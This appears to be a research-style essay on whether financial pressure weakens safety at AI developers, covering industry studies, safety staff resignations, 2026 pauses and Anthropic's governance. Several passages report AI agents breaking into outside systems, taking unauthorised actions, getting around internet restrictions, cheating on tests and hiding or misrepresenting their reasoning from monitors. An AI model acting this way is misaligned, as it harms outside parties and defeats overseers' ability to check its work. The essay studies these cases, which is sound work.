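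*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in the regions where the law changed with plants in regions where it had always been narrow. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, toxic releases to the ground rose by 5% to 9% more at plants whose parents had gained protection. Those plants also did 15% to 17% less to reduce pollution through changes to their production process, such as modifying equipment. Their output did not measurably change, so higher production does not explain the extra pollution.

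A shortage of cash seems to have made the problem worse. Akey and Appel found that the increase came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries and from parents that were close to financial distress or already faced environmental claims. It also came from companies whose executives stood to gain from a more volatile share price, which is consistent with the concern about stock options at AI developers.

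The result depends on the assumption that pollution in both groups of regions would have followed the same trend without the ruling. Plants also report their own releases, and legal protection could have changed how carefully they did so. In a 2018 draft, Akey and Appel estimated a 10% increase, somewhat higher than the revised figure.

A later study found that adding one layer to a company's corporate structure was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, a much larger figure than the earlier study's, according to Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is only a correlation, and a company planning to pollute more has an obvious reason to add a layer first.

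### A forecast the company might miss

Analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' quarterly profits, and a company's share price can drop sharply if it misses a forecast even slightly. eBay's shares fell by 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked at companies that had exactly met or only just beaten their earnings forecast, because these were the most likely to have strained to meet it. They matched earnings data with federal injury records from 2002 to 2011, covering 868 companies. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reported that about one worker in 24 was injured at these companies, compared with one in 27 at the others. This difference of roughly 12% remained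 after Caskey and Ozel accounted for other differences between companies.

Injuries were more common where companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. Both patterns are consistent with managers cutting safety spending and rushing work to meet a financial target. The link between financial pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, since agencies can reject bidders with poor safety records. Companies seem to protect workers better under this pressure when injuries quickly cost them money.

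The main weakness is that companies partly choose whether they meet the forecast. A busy quarter could bring long hours, more injuries and slightly higher profits without anyone trying to hit a target. On the other hand, some companies that cut corners and still missed the forecast were in the comparison group, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

Airline data help separate the effect of profit targets from the effect of lacking money. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes an analysis by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their goal, and each 10% of distance from the goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. If lack of money alone explained accidents, airlines far below their goal should have had the worst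 record. Rose assumed that accidents either rise or fall steadily as profit grows, so that model could not have shown this pattern.

The stock market may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers of these companies also discuss safety more often on earnings calls. This doesn't rule out harm from earnings pressure, since analysts can notice a bad safety record and still set a forecast that managers may cut corners to meet.

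In coal mining, the harm from a stock-market listing seems to outweigh any such benefit. Gilje and Wittry, in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, find that safety at US mines gets much worse under listed companies, mainly in the mines where productivity rises most. They suggest this is because shareholders of a listed company know less about what its managers are doing, and because private owners often have ties to the local community. This explanation involves more than quarterly forecasts, so it only partly supports the earnings-target theory.

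### Owners who push for profit

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit some years later. Their buyouts are a good test of how strong profit-seeking owners affect safety, because the firms can replace managers and offer large rewards for results.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and colleagues, 2021) found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after private equity buyouts of listed US companies. The study used federal survey data to compare rates at the companies' workplaces before and after the buyouts. The fall was between 11% and 15%, according to Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. Jonathan Cohn had expected injuries to rise, as Texas McCombs' *Workplace Injuries Decline After Private Equity Buyouts* reported.

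In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues found no such fall in injuries at companies that were already private, and linked the improvement to relief from short-term market pressure. This indirectly supports Caskey and Ozel. It also seems to conflict with the earlier finding on debt, because buyouts usually add debt and should therefore have made injuries more common. Perhaps relief from quarterly forecasts mattered more than the extra borrowing.

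Private equity firms choose companies they think they can improve, so safety might have improved there anyway. Neither underreporting by workers who fear for their jobs nor outsourcing of dangerous jobs looks like the main explanation for the fall in injuries, because the fall didn't track job cuts and the cuts were mostly at safer workplaces.

The results were much worse in nursing homes. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) estimate that going to a home owned by private equity raised patients' risk of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by 11%. The data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and 1,674 homes that private equity firms bought between 2000 and 2017.

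A simple before-and-after comparison showed an increase in the death rate of only about 2%. But the homes took in healthier patients after the purchase, which hid part of any decline in care. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used how far patients lived from each nursing home. People tend to pick a home nearby, but distance shouldn't affect how ill they are, so it can stand in for a random choice. This method gave an increase of 11%, or between one and two extra deaths per 100 patients.

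After the purchases, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, spent 3% less time per patient. Interest payments more than tripled, and quality fell mainly in nursing homes with larger financial liabilities. Some of the harm that people blame on greedy owners may therefore have come from a shortage of cash, although those owners chose to take on the debt.

The distance method can't correct for the fact that private equity firms don't buy nursing homes at random. Gupta and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each home with its own past, but they acknowledge that homes private equity never bought might have fared differently under its ownership. They also cite less alarming studies. One found little sign of worse care at five chains in Ohio but didn't examine deaths, and two found that homes owned by private equity did as well as others or better during the COVID-19 pandemic.

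The best explanation for the opposite results is probably that owners determined to raise profit prevent harm only when it reduces profit. An injured factory worker costs the owner money through lost production, compensation and higher wages for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw put the total at roughly $99,000 per injury, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. Private equity owners were also more likely to later sell a company through a stock-market listing when its injuries had fallen more. A nursing home can lose much less from poor care, because many patients can't judge its quality and the government supplies 75% of the average home's revenue.

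### Which pressure has the best evidence

The evidence that financial pressure makes companies less safe is strongest for cash shortages. Researchers have linked these shortages to worse safety at airlines and in many other industries, and Cohn and Wardlaw were able to study changes in cash that had nothing to do with safety. The evidence is weaker for very large companies, since Rose found no clear link at the biggest airlines.

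The evidence that earnings targets make companies less safe is good but less certain. Caskey and Ozel show plausible ways that pressure to meet a forecast could cause injuries, and the buyout results are consistent with this, but nobody has assigned forecasts to companies at random or found an equally good substitute. Strong profit-seeking owners have no consistent effect on safety.

### What carries over to AI developers

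The kind of financial pressure with the strongest evidence fits Anthropic's situation least at the moment. Even without any revenue, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover nearly two years of purchase and lease commitments at the rate due over the next twelve months. OpenAI is a closer match because of its revenue shortfall and slow fundraising.

A department can be short of resources even when the company is rich. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. Federal investigators partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to cut costs even though BP was making billions of dollars a year. At an AI developer, the scarce resource may be computing power. If managers have promised the chips to customers, testers can run short of them even when the company has plenty of money.

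Earnings targets matter more to Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly. Analysts can compare its results with their forecasts every quarter, and managers could improve a weak quarter's results by shortening tests to launch a model before the quarter ends. The founders' votes make it hard for investors to dismiss managers over a missed forecast, which may weaken the temptation to do this. But many employees hold valuable shares and would lose money if the price fell.

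The size of these effects can't be applied to AI developers. Researchers would need more than 1,700 accidents to distinguish a 10% difference in accident rates between two equally large groups of companies from chance. With luck, the handful of AI developers will never have that many serious accidents. The disasters they fear most have never happened, so there is no rate to compare with their finances.

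Minor incidents are more common, but counting them would raise the same problem Rose had with the largest airlines, because a developer that looks harder for problems will report more of them. Fewer minor incidents also wouldn't prove that a disaster had become less likely, because the precautions that stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice are different from those that stop it from helping someone attack a power grid.

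*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies already share the conditions that preceded earlier disasters, including constant rush work and short-term financial thinking. The paper relies on case histories, such as Boeing's 737 MAX. These can show how pressure leads to an accident but not how often it does, because companies that rushed and had no accident rarely become case histories.

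The workplace studies may also understate the danger to outsiders. Employees can quit, join a union or ask for more pay when their work becomes dangerous, yet injuries still rise when money is tight. Someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack has no such bargaining power. Akey and Appel's study is a closer comparison because pollution harms people outside the company, but the comparison is imperfect because regulators can measure the chemicals in pounds and identify the plant.

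Researchers could learn more by studying precautions instead of accidents. If developers published how many days they tested each model and how much computing power the testers had, researchers could check whether either figure fell when cash ran low or a quarter was about to end. Akey and Appel similarly measured industrial plants' efforts to reduce pollution, which fell by a larger percentage than pollution rose.

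## What has happened when safety staff at AI companies objected?

Safety staff who objected on their own have usually left without visibly changing the decisions they objected to. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times in 2026, but mostly after one of their models had caused an incident or done something alarming in a test.

The public record probably makes safety staff look weaker than they are, because a researcher who loses an argument may resign and publish a letter about it, while one who persuades a manager to wait another week has no reason to tell anybody.

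### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a specialist in alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI's promise of 20% applied only to the chips it had secured by July 2023. If its supply later grew tenfold, it could keep the promise while giving the team just 2% of its chips. OpenAI also left unclear whether the team would get the full 20% in each of the four years or spread across all four, an average of 5% a year.

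Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never came close to getting 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI has not published usage figures that could confirm or refute this.

Sutskever and Leike resigned the day after OpenAI launched its new flagship model, GPT-4o. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its work to other research groups. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

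Leike's case is clearer than Sutskever's. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman the previous November, so he had other reasons to leave, and he said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike asked for computing power, apparently didn't get it, and joined Anthropic two weeks later. OpenAI lost a senior researcher to a rival, but there is no sign that the dispute delayed a product. The dispute also added to a wider complaint, and in June current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly asked for protection from retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

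### The resignations of 2026

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The team of about half a dozen people mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganisation and made the team's head, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. Nobody has shown that managers refused the team anything, so the closure is weak evidence of a dispute over safety.

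By August, Achiam had left. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Losing that many senior people in a short time could make safety work harder, whatever their reasons for leaving.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, also resigned in February. He wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. But he didn't name a specific product, request or decision, so outsiders can't tell what Anthropic could have done to keep him.

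Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, was much blunter when he resigned in September. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before he had earned the right to keep his shares.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI systems with little or no human help. Anthropic has not agreed to a ban, though it now wants the law to limit the practice.

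The most useful account of why such objections fail is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), though Zarkesh wasn't on the safety staff. Zarkesh describes joining Anthropic in October 2024 to work on model capabilities, rising to lead a research infrastructure team, and quitting about two years later. The letter, which describes no greedy executives, argues that people who believe their company is safer than its rivals have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, so they can justify almost any compromise that stops it from falling behind.

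On this account, a safety team can lose even if nobody making the decision cares about the share price. Suppose the testers ask for six more weeks. A manager who thinks a worse company would use those weeks to take the lead can sincerely reply that waiting is more dangerous. Zarkesh adds that this gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of its competitors, because racing them would be harder to defend if it thought well of them.

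Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a good deal of credit, including for delaying its next model and moving researchers to safety work, both after he left. One former employee's view of the company's reasoning is hard to check, especially since he says much of his conviction developed after his departure.

### A letter to the government

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies together published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that process.

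They addressed the government and did not ask their employers to delay anything. The statement said that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. There was also a practical reason to address the government, because competitors that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law.

The letter had some support from management. Dario Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

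Support varied between companies. Andrew Trask, whose count appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, matched the first day's signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The difference doesn't prove that Anthropic's staff worry three times as much as OpenAI's. An employee takes little career risk by signing something the chief executive has signed. LinkedIn profiles are also a rough measure of staff numbers.

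Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the statement was far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a warning about it by praising better commutes. Mowshowitz replied that so many senior people were willing to sign because the wording was mild, and that a plan for slowing down has to exist before anyone can use it.

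Both can be right. The letter put many employees and executives on record as wanting the option of a slowdown, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the idea later. But the companies gave up nothing by endorsing it, so their endorsement is little evidence of what they would sacrifice for a slowdown.

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The only unconditional promise, as in Anthropic's later share filing, was of outside evaluators. The limits on speed would come through agreement among companies in democratic countries, and later with other governments. He argued that coordination would let developers take time for safety work without losing commercial advantage.

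The essay borrowed its title phrase from the employees' letter, but Amodei gave two other reasons for changing his mind: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in the OpenAI incident a large group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He didn't give Coxon's resignation, which came only days before the essay, as a reason.

### Doubts about models nobody has released

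Mills reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (24 November 2026) that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The sources gave technical reasons. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on those tests. Researchers also check a model's written reasoning for problems, but the newest internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or made it misleading. If the sources are right, extra weeks of testing may not help much, because testers can't trust the test results or the written reasoning.

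Several employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that a model can be dangerous even before its release, and that it might accept delays that hurt its own business.

Mills's article relies on two dozen unnamed sources, which is a lot for a news story but a small fraction of the roughly 16,000 people who work at the two companies. A reporter looking for worried employees will also mostly find people who are worried. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the article included no executive's response to the specific charge about profits. The article is good evidence of a serious internal dispute, but it gives little indication of how many people are on each side.

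The dispute reached Congress quickly. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, said that Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees.

### When the companies did slow down

Both companies also accepted delays in 2026, some of them substantial.

| When | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused model training | Its agents had broken into outside systems during a test |
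| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and slowed the release of its Astra model | It could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest danger level for cyberattacks |
| August | Anthropic paused some training and outside cybersecurity tests | Claude models had taken unauthorised actions during tests |
| September | OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent had got around internet restrictions, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its permitted limits |
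| November | Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay |

Anthropic's August pause somewhat weakens the idea that it is always more cautious than OpenAI. On 14 August, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI announced a pause four days later, and Anthropic disclosed a partial one on 31 August. Anthropic told product teams to stop developing new features and had people who normally train models work on safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work.

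Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had installed monitoring that alerts its safety teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time. This gives safety staff a practical advantage that they lack in the release decision described earlier, where the launch goes ahead unless someone can stop it.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. This is the strongest case of a company giving up a product, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and planned to release it in October. Nobody can say how much of OpenAI's later revenue shortfall came from this decision and how much from the weak reception of GPT-6.2.

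Anthropic's decision to move the start of training from November to January is the best evidence that a listed company can still delay training. The company said it would wait longer if safety work hadn't progressed enough by then. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Smaller research projects continued, which makes up for part of the lost time.

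The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, and a delay in training affects sales only months later, when the finished model would have gone on sale. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders will sell at the first sign of caution.

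### What is known about safety budgets

No leading AI developer appears to have published an audited figure for its safety spending. US accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research and development costs, but not to separate out safety research. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining risks, but he didn't give a number.

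In August Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in April. That is just under 3% of the 5,300 employees that The Week's *Anthropic* counted in November. Assuming each engineer costs $1 million a year, the group would cost $150 million a year, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. UA.News reported that for the November delay the company had moved dozens more engineers from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving over 100 others.

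These numbers measure changes, not totals, and they combine different kinds of work. Preventing model theft protects the company's most valuable property as well as the public, and customers pay for reliability. A company could double its reported safety budget by relabelling teams, so an audited figure would be useful only if the definition of safety spending stayed the same from year to year.

### Did staff cause the pauses?

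Incidents and test results explain when most of the pauses happened. Four of the five decisions in the table followed one of these, often within weeks. Altman said that the July break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. There is no public record of him saying that a memo from the safety team had a similar effect.

Somebody has to notice an incident, work out what happened and tell managers how bad it is. People had to test Astra before OpenAI could say that it was unable to rule out the highest danger level for the model. Safety staff had influence here through their ordinary work, probably more than they would have had by protesting.

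Fear of losing researchers may have helped too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would leave without a pause. He is an outsider guessing at the company's motives, though recent departures make his guess plausible.

Governments had also imposed delays. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. A company loses less by voluntarily holding back a dangerous model if it expects the government to delay the release anyway.

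The November delay is the most likely case of staff influence, because Anthropic said that no incident or specific security concern prompted it. The Axios article can't have caused the delay, since Anthropic's reply in that article already mentioned it. The internal arguments that Mills described could have, but so could politics. Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing a federal safety law, just as power in Congress was about to shift. He presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following such a law.

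Dated internal records would settle much of this. If managers had refused testers' requests for the same pauses before the incidents, then they changed their minds because of the incidents. If managers had already agreed to the pauses, staff deserve more of the credit.

### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a way to understand this pattern in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and argue. Voice works best when managers believe the person might leave, but the person usually has to stay to use it.

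Leading AI researchers have unusually strong influence over their employers because few people can do their job and rivals would hire them immediately. They lose most of that influence when they resign. OpenAI had a reason to listen to Leike while he might still leave, but after he left, it could dissolve the team without the risk of losing him.

Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics. His example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks. If worried researchers keep moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, or out of the industry, their former teams will raise fewer objections.

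Staying also carries a risk. Hirschman described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War became the Johnson administration's accepted dissenters. Colleagues knew what they would say and discounted it, while their presence reassured everyone that the government had heard the other side. Anthropic's alignment lead can write publicly, as Mills reported, that AI development is quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and still keep his job. That is far better than having to stay silent, but it doesn't mean the company will act on his objections.

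A dissatisfied railway customer can forget about the trains, but these researchers would still be harmed after leaving if the company caused the catastrophe they fear. Hirschman expected such people to keep fighting the organisation from outside, and Coxon and Zarkesh have both done so.

Exit can also put pressure on other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He claims that after a few of these messages, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports the same tactic.

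The claim comes from the company that benefits, and the essay doesn't say which practices spread this way. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the tactic but worries that recruits may name a practice mainly to show they fit in, which would mislead the rival about what candidates want.

Employee leverage doesn't always serve safety. Its most successful use so far was in November 2023, when OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. Hundreds of people wanted the same simple thing and could all walk out in the same week. Safety disputes usually involve a small team and a technical question that colleagues disagree about.

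### What shares do to leverage

Anthropic's listing made many of its employees rich, but estimates of how many vary widely. The Week wrote that nearly all 5,300 employees were now millionaires, while Fore's article mentioned hundreds. Sacra had earlier estimated 2,800, including former employees.

Many staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to El País' *Millonarios, austeros y adictos al trabajo*. A researcher with $10 million in shares who did so would still hold $9 million, and a delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost them $450,000. That is a lot of money for someone to risk when deciding whether a test result is worrying enough to report.

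But the share price rose when Anthropic announced its delay, and the same researcher would have gained about $1.4 million on paper that day. If shareholders come to see careful testing as a sign of a well-run company, owning shares will encourage staff to be cautious instead of discouraging them. A one-day rise is far too little evidence that this has happened.

Wealth also makes it easier to resign or refuse an instruction, because a researcher who has sold enough shares to live on doesn't need the salary. The financial pressure is probably worst for people whose shares haven't vested, because they would lose those shares by leaving. As more employees sell, Anthropic's staff may become more independent, though some of the most independent will retire.

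Some early staff promised much of their equity to charity. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity and said that all the co-founders had done so. A pledge reduces what an employee could personally earn from a rushed launch, but the employee still has a reason to want a high share price because the charity would get more money. An employee who expects the donation to save lives may even feel obliged to protect the share price, which is another form of Zarkesh's problem.

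### If AI does the research

Researchers have leverage because AI companies can't build their next models without them, but that dependence is starting to weaken. Anthropic said that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

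Suppose a company needs 1,000 researchers to train its next model, and 300 threaten to quit over safety. Managers have to negotiate. If AI agents later do most of the work and 100 people can supervise them, the company can let all 300 leave and still have more staff than it needs. It can also choose the 100 supervisors partly for their willingness to launch new models.

The people who remain might gain leverage, at least for a while. Each would direct far more work than a researcher does now, so losing even five of them could stop a training run. A company also can't safely hand safety work to models that hide their reasoning from the people checking it. But this leverage would protect only a small group, and with so few people, its members would find it harder to speak anonymously to a journalist or regulator.

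Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving capabilities. Amodei's proposed law would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Such waits slow the automation of research but don't stop it. Researchers who expect to have less leverage in two years have good reason to use it now, and to ask for something that will outlast it, such as a written right to delay a release.

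## Can ownership rules protect safety decisions from shareholders?

A written right to delay a release offers little protection if shareholders can vote out the directors who granted it. Ownership rules can prevent this, and at Anthropic and OpenAI they largely do. These rules are much less effective at making managers choose safety in the first place, and they offer almost no defence against employees and suppliers who threaten to leave.

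### What Delaware asks of directors

Delaware added public benefit corporations to its company law in 2013. Section 365 of that law requires their directors to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of outsiders and the company's public purpose, but it doesn't set how much weight each should get. Directors who accepted the testers' six-week delay would comply, and directors who refused it after a serious discussion probably would too.

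The section also protects that balance from lawsuits, much as the business judgment rule protects ordinary decisions. A director's ownership of company shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest. Directors also owe no duty to outsiders merely because the company's public purpose would benefit them. A hospital that loses its computers in an AI-assisted attack can still try to sue the company for negligence, but it can't sue the directors for giving safety too little weight.

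Under section 367, only shareholders can sue over how the board balances competing interests. They must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Listing therefore made Anthropic's board far easier to sue. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), so shareholders then needed about $19 billion of stock to sue. At $106.45, the price the shares reached when Anthropic announced its training delay, they need about 18,800 shares.

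Some of Anthropic's employees probably own enough shares to sue. A group of worried researchers could in principle argue in court that the board had neglected the public benefit, which they couldn't do at an ordinary company. They would probably lose unless the directors had barely discussed the matter. An investor annoyed by a long delay could use the same section of the law to argue that the board had given the public benefit too much weight, and would face the same obstacle.

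The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The law doesn't require an outside audit of that report.

The evidence on permissive laws of this kind isn't encouraging. More than thirty US states have constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider employees, customers and communities when they sell a company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, examined more than 100 sales to private equity firms under those statutes. Directors negotiated gains for shareholders, executives and themselves, but very rarely for anyone else, and the few protections they obtained for others were mostly cosmetic.

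Those directors had made no public promise about their company's purpose, and Delaware's law is firmer because it requires directors to balance interests rather than merely allowing them to. Shareholders' financial interests are also hardest to ignore during a sale. Even so, the study suggests that directors who are free to protect outsiders often won't do so unless something else pushes them.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

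In a company with one class of shares, whoever owns the most shares has the most votes. Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors, separates ownership from votes almost completely:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Any claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, where all Class A shares together have 49.9% | Yes |
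| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that, according to the filing, buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of these votes.

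Each founder has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, so four founders can control it but Amodei can't do so alone. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, or about 1.5% of the company. Four founders who together own less than 6% of Anthropic can therefore outvote everyone else.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the Class F vote, according to Lichtenberg. The pledges somewhat weaken their financial reason to rush a release, but at $106.45 a share, a founder who kept 20% would still own about $5 billion of stock.

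If the founders can't agree, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three against three. If 60% of Class A votes then favour a proposal, so do 60% of the Class F votes, and the proposal passes. Public investors therefore gain real power when the founders are deadlocked, which might well happen during an argument over safety.

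The founders' control starts to expire when the number of qualifying founders stays below three for 90 days in a row, and Anthropic takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that reviewed the final prospectus. The board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. An investor who won an election could replace only some of the directors that year, and the trust would still elect the majority.

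Four of the trust's five seats are filled. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety, and the trustees' careers support that view. Their limited safety expertise may matter less than it seems, because staff can explain technical dangers to them, while the courage to overrule a popular chief executive has to come from the trustees themselves.

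### Who could delay a model?

Amodei can delay a model himself, as he did in November, and a majority of the board can order him to. Shareholders don't vote on the decision. If four founders objected to the delay, they could replace at most three of the seven directors. Public investors could sell their shares or sue. A chief executive and board who agree on caution are therefore very well protected from shareholders.

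Forcing a delay on a reluctant chief executive is harder. The trust can't order a delay, because it doesn't set strategy or run the company from day to day. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them with others who would act. They would also have to hear about the danger in time.

The prospectus doesn't seem to specify which release decisions must go to the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he hadn't seen any explicit rule requiring it. The board has a safety and risk committee, but the committee can object only to releases that are brought to it. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

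The same majority of directors could also force the release of a model that Amodei wanted to hold back. The rules establish who has power over safety, but using it well is left to those people.

### Who could replace the chief executive?

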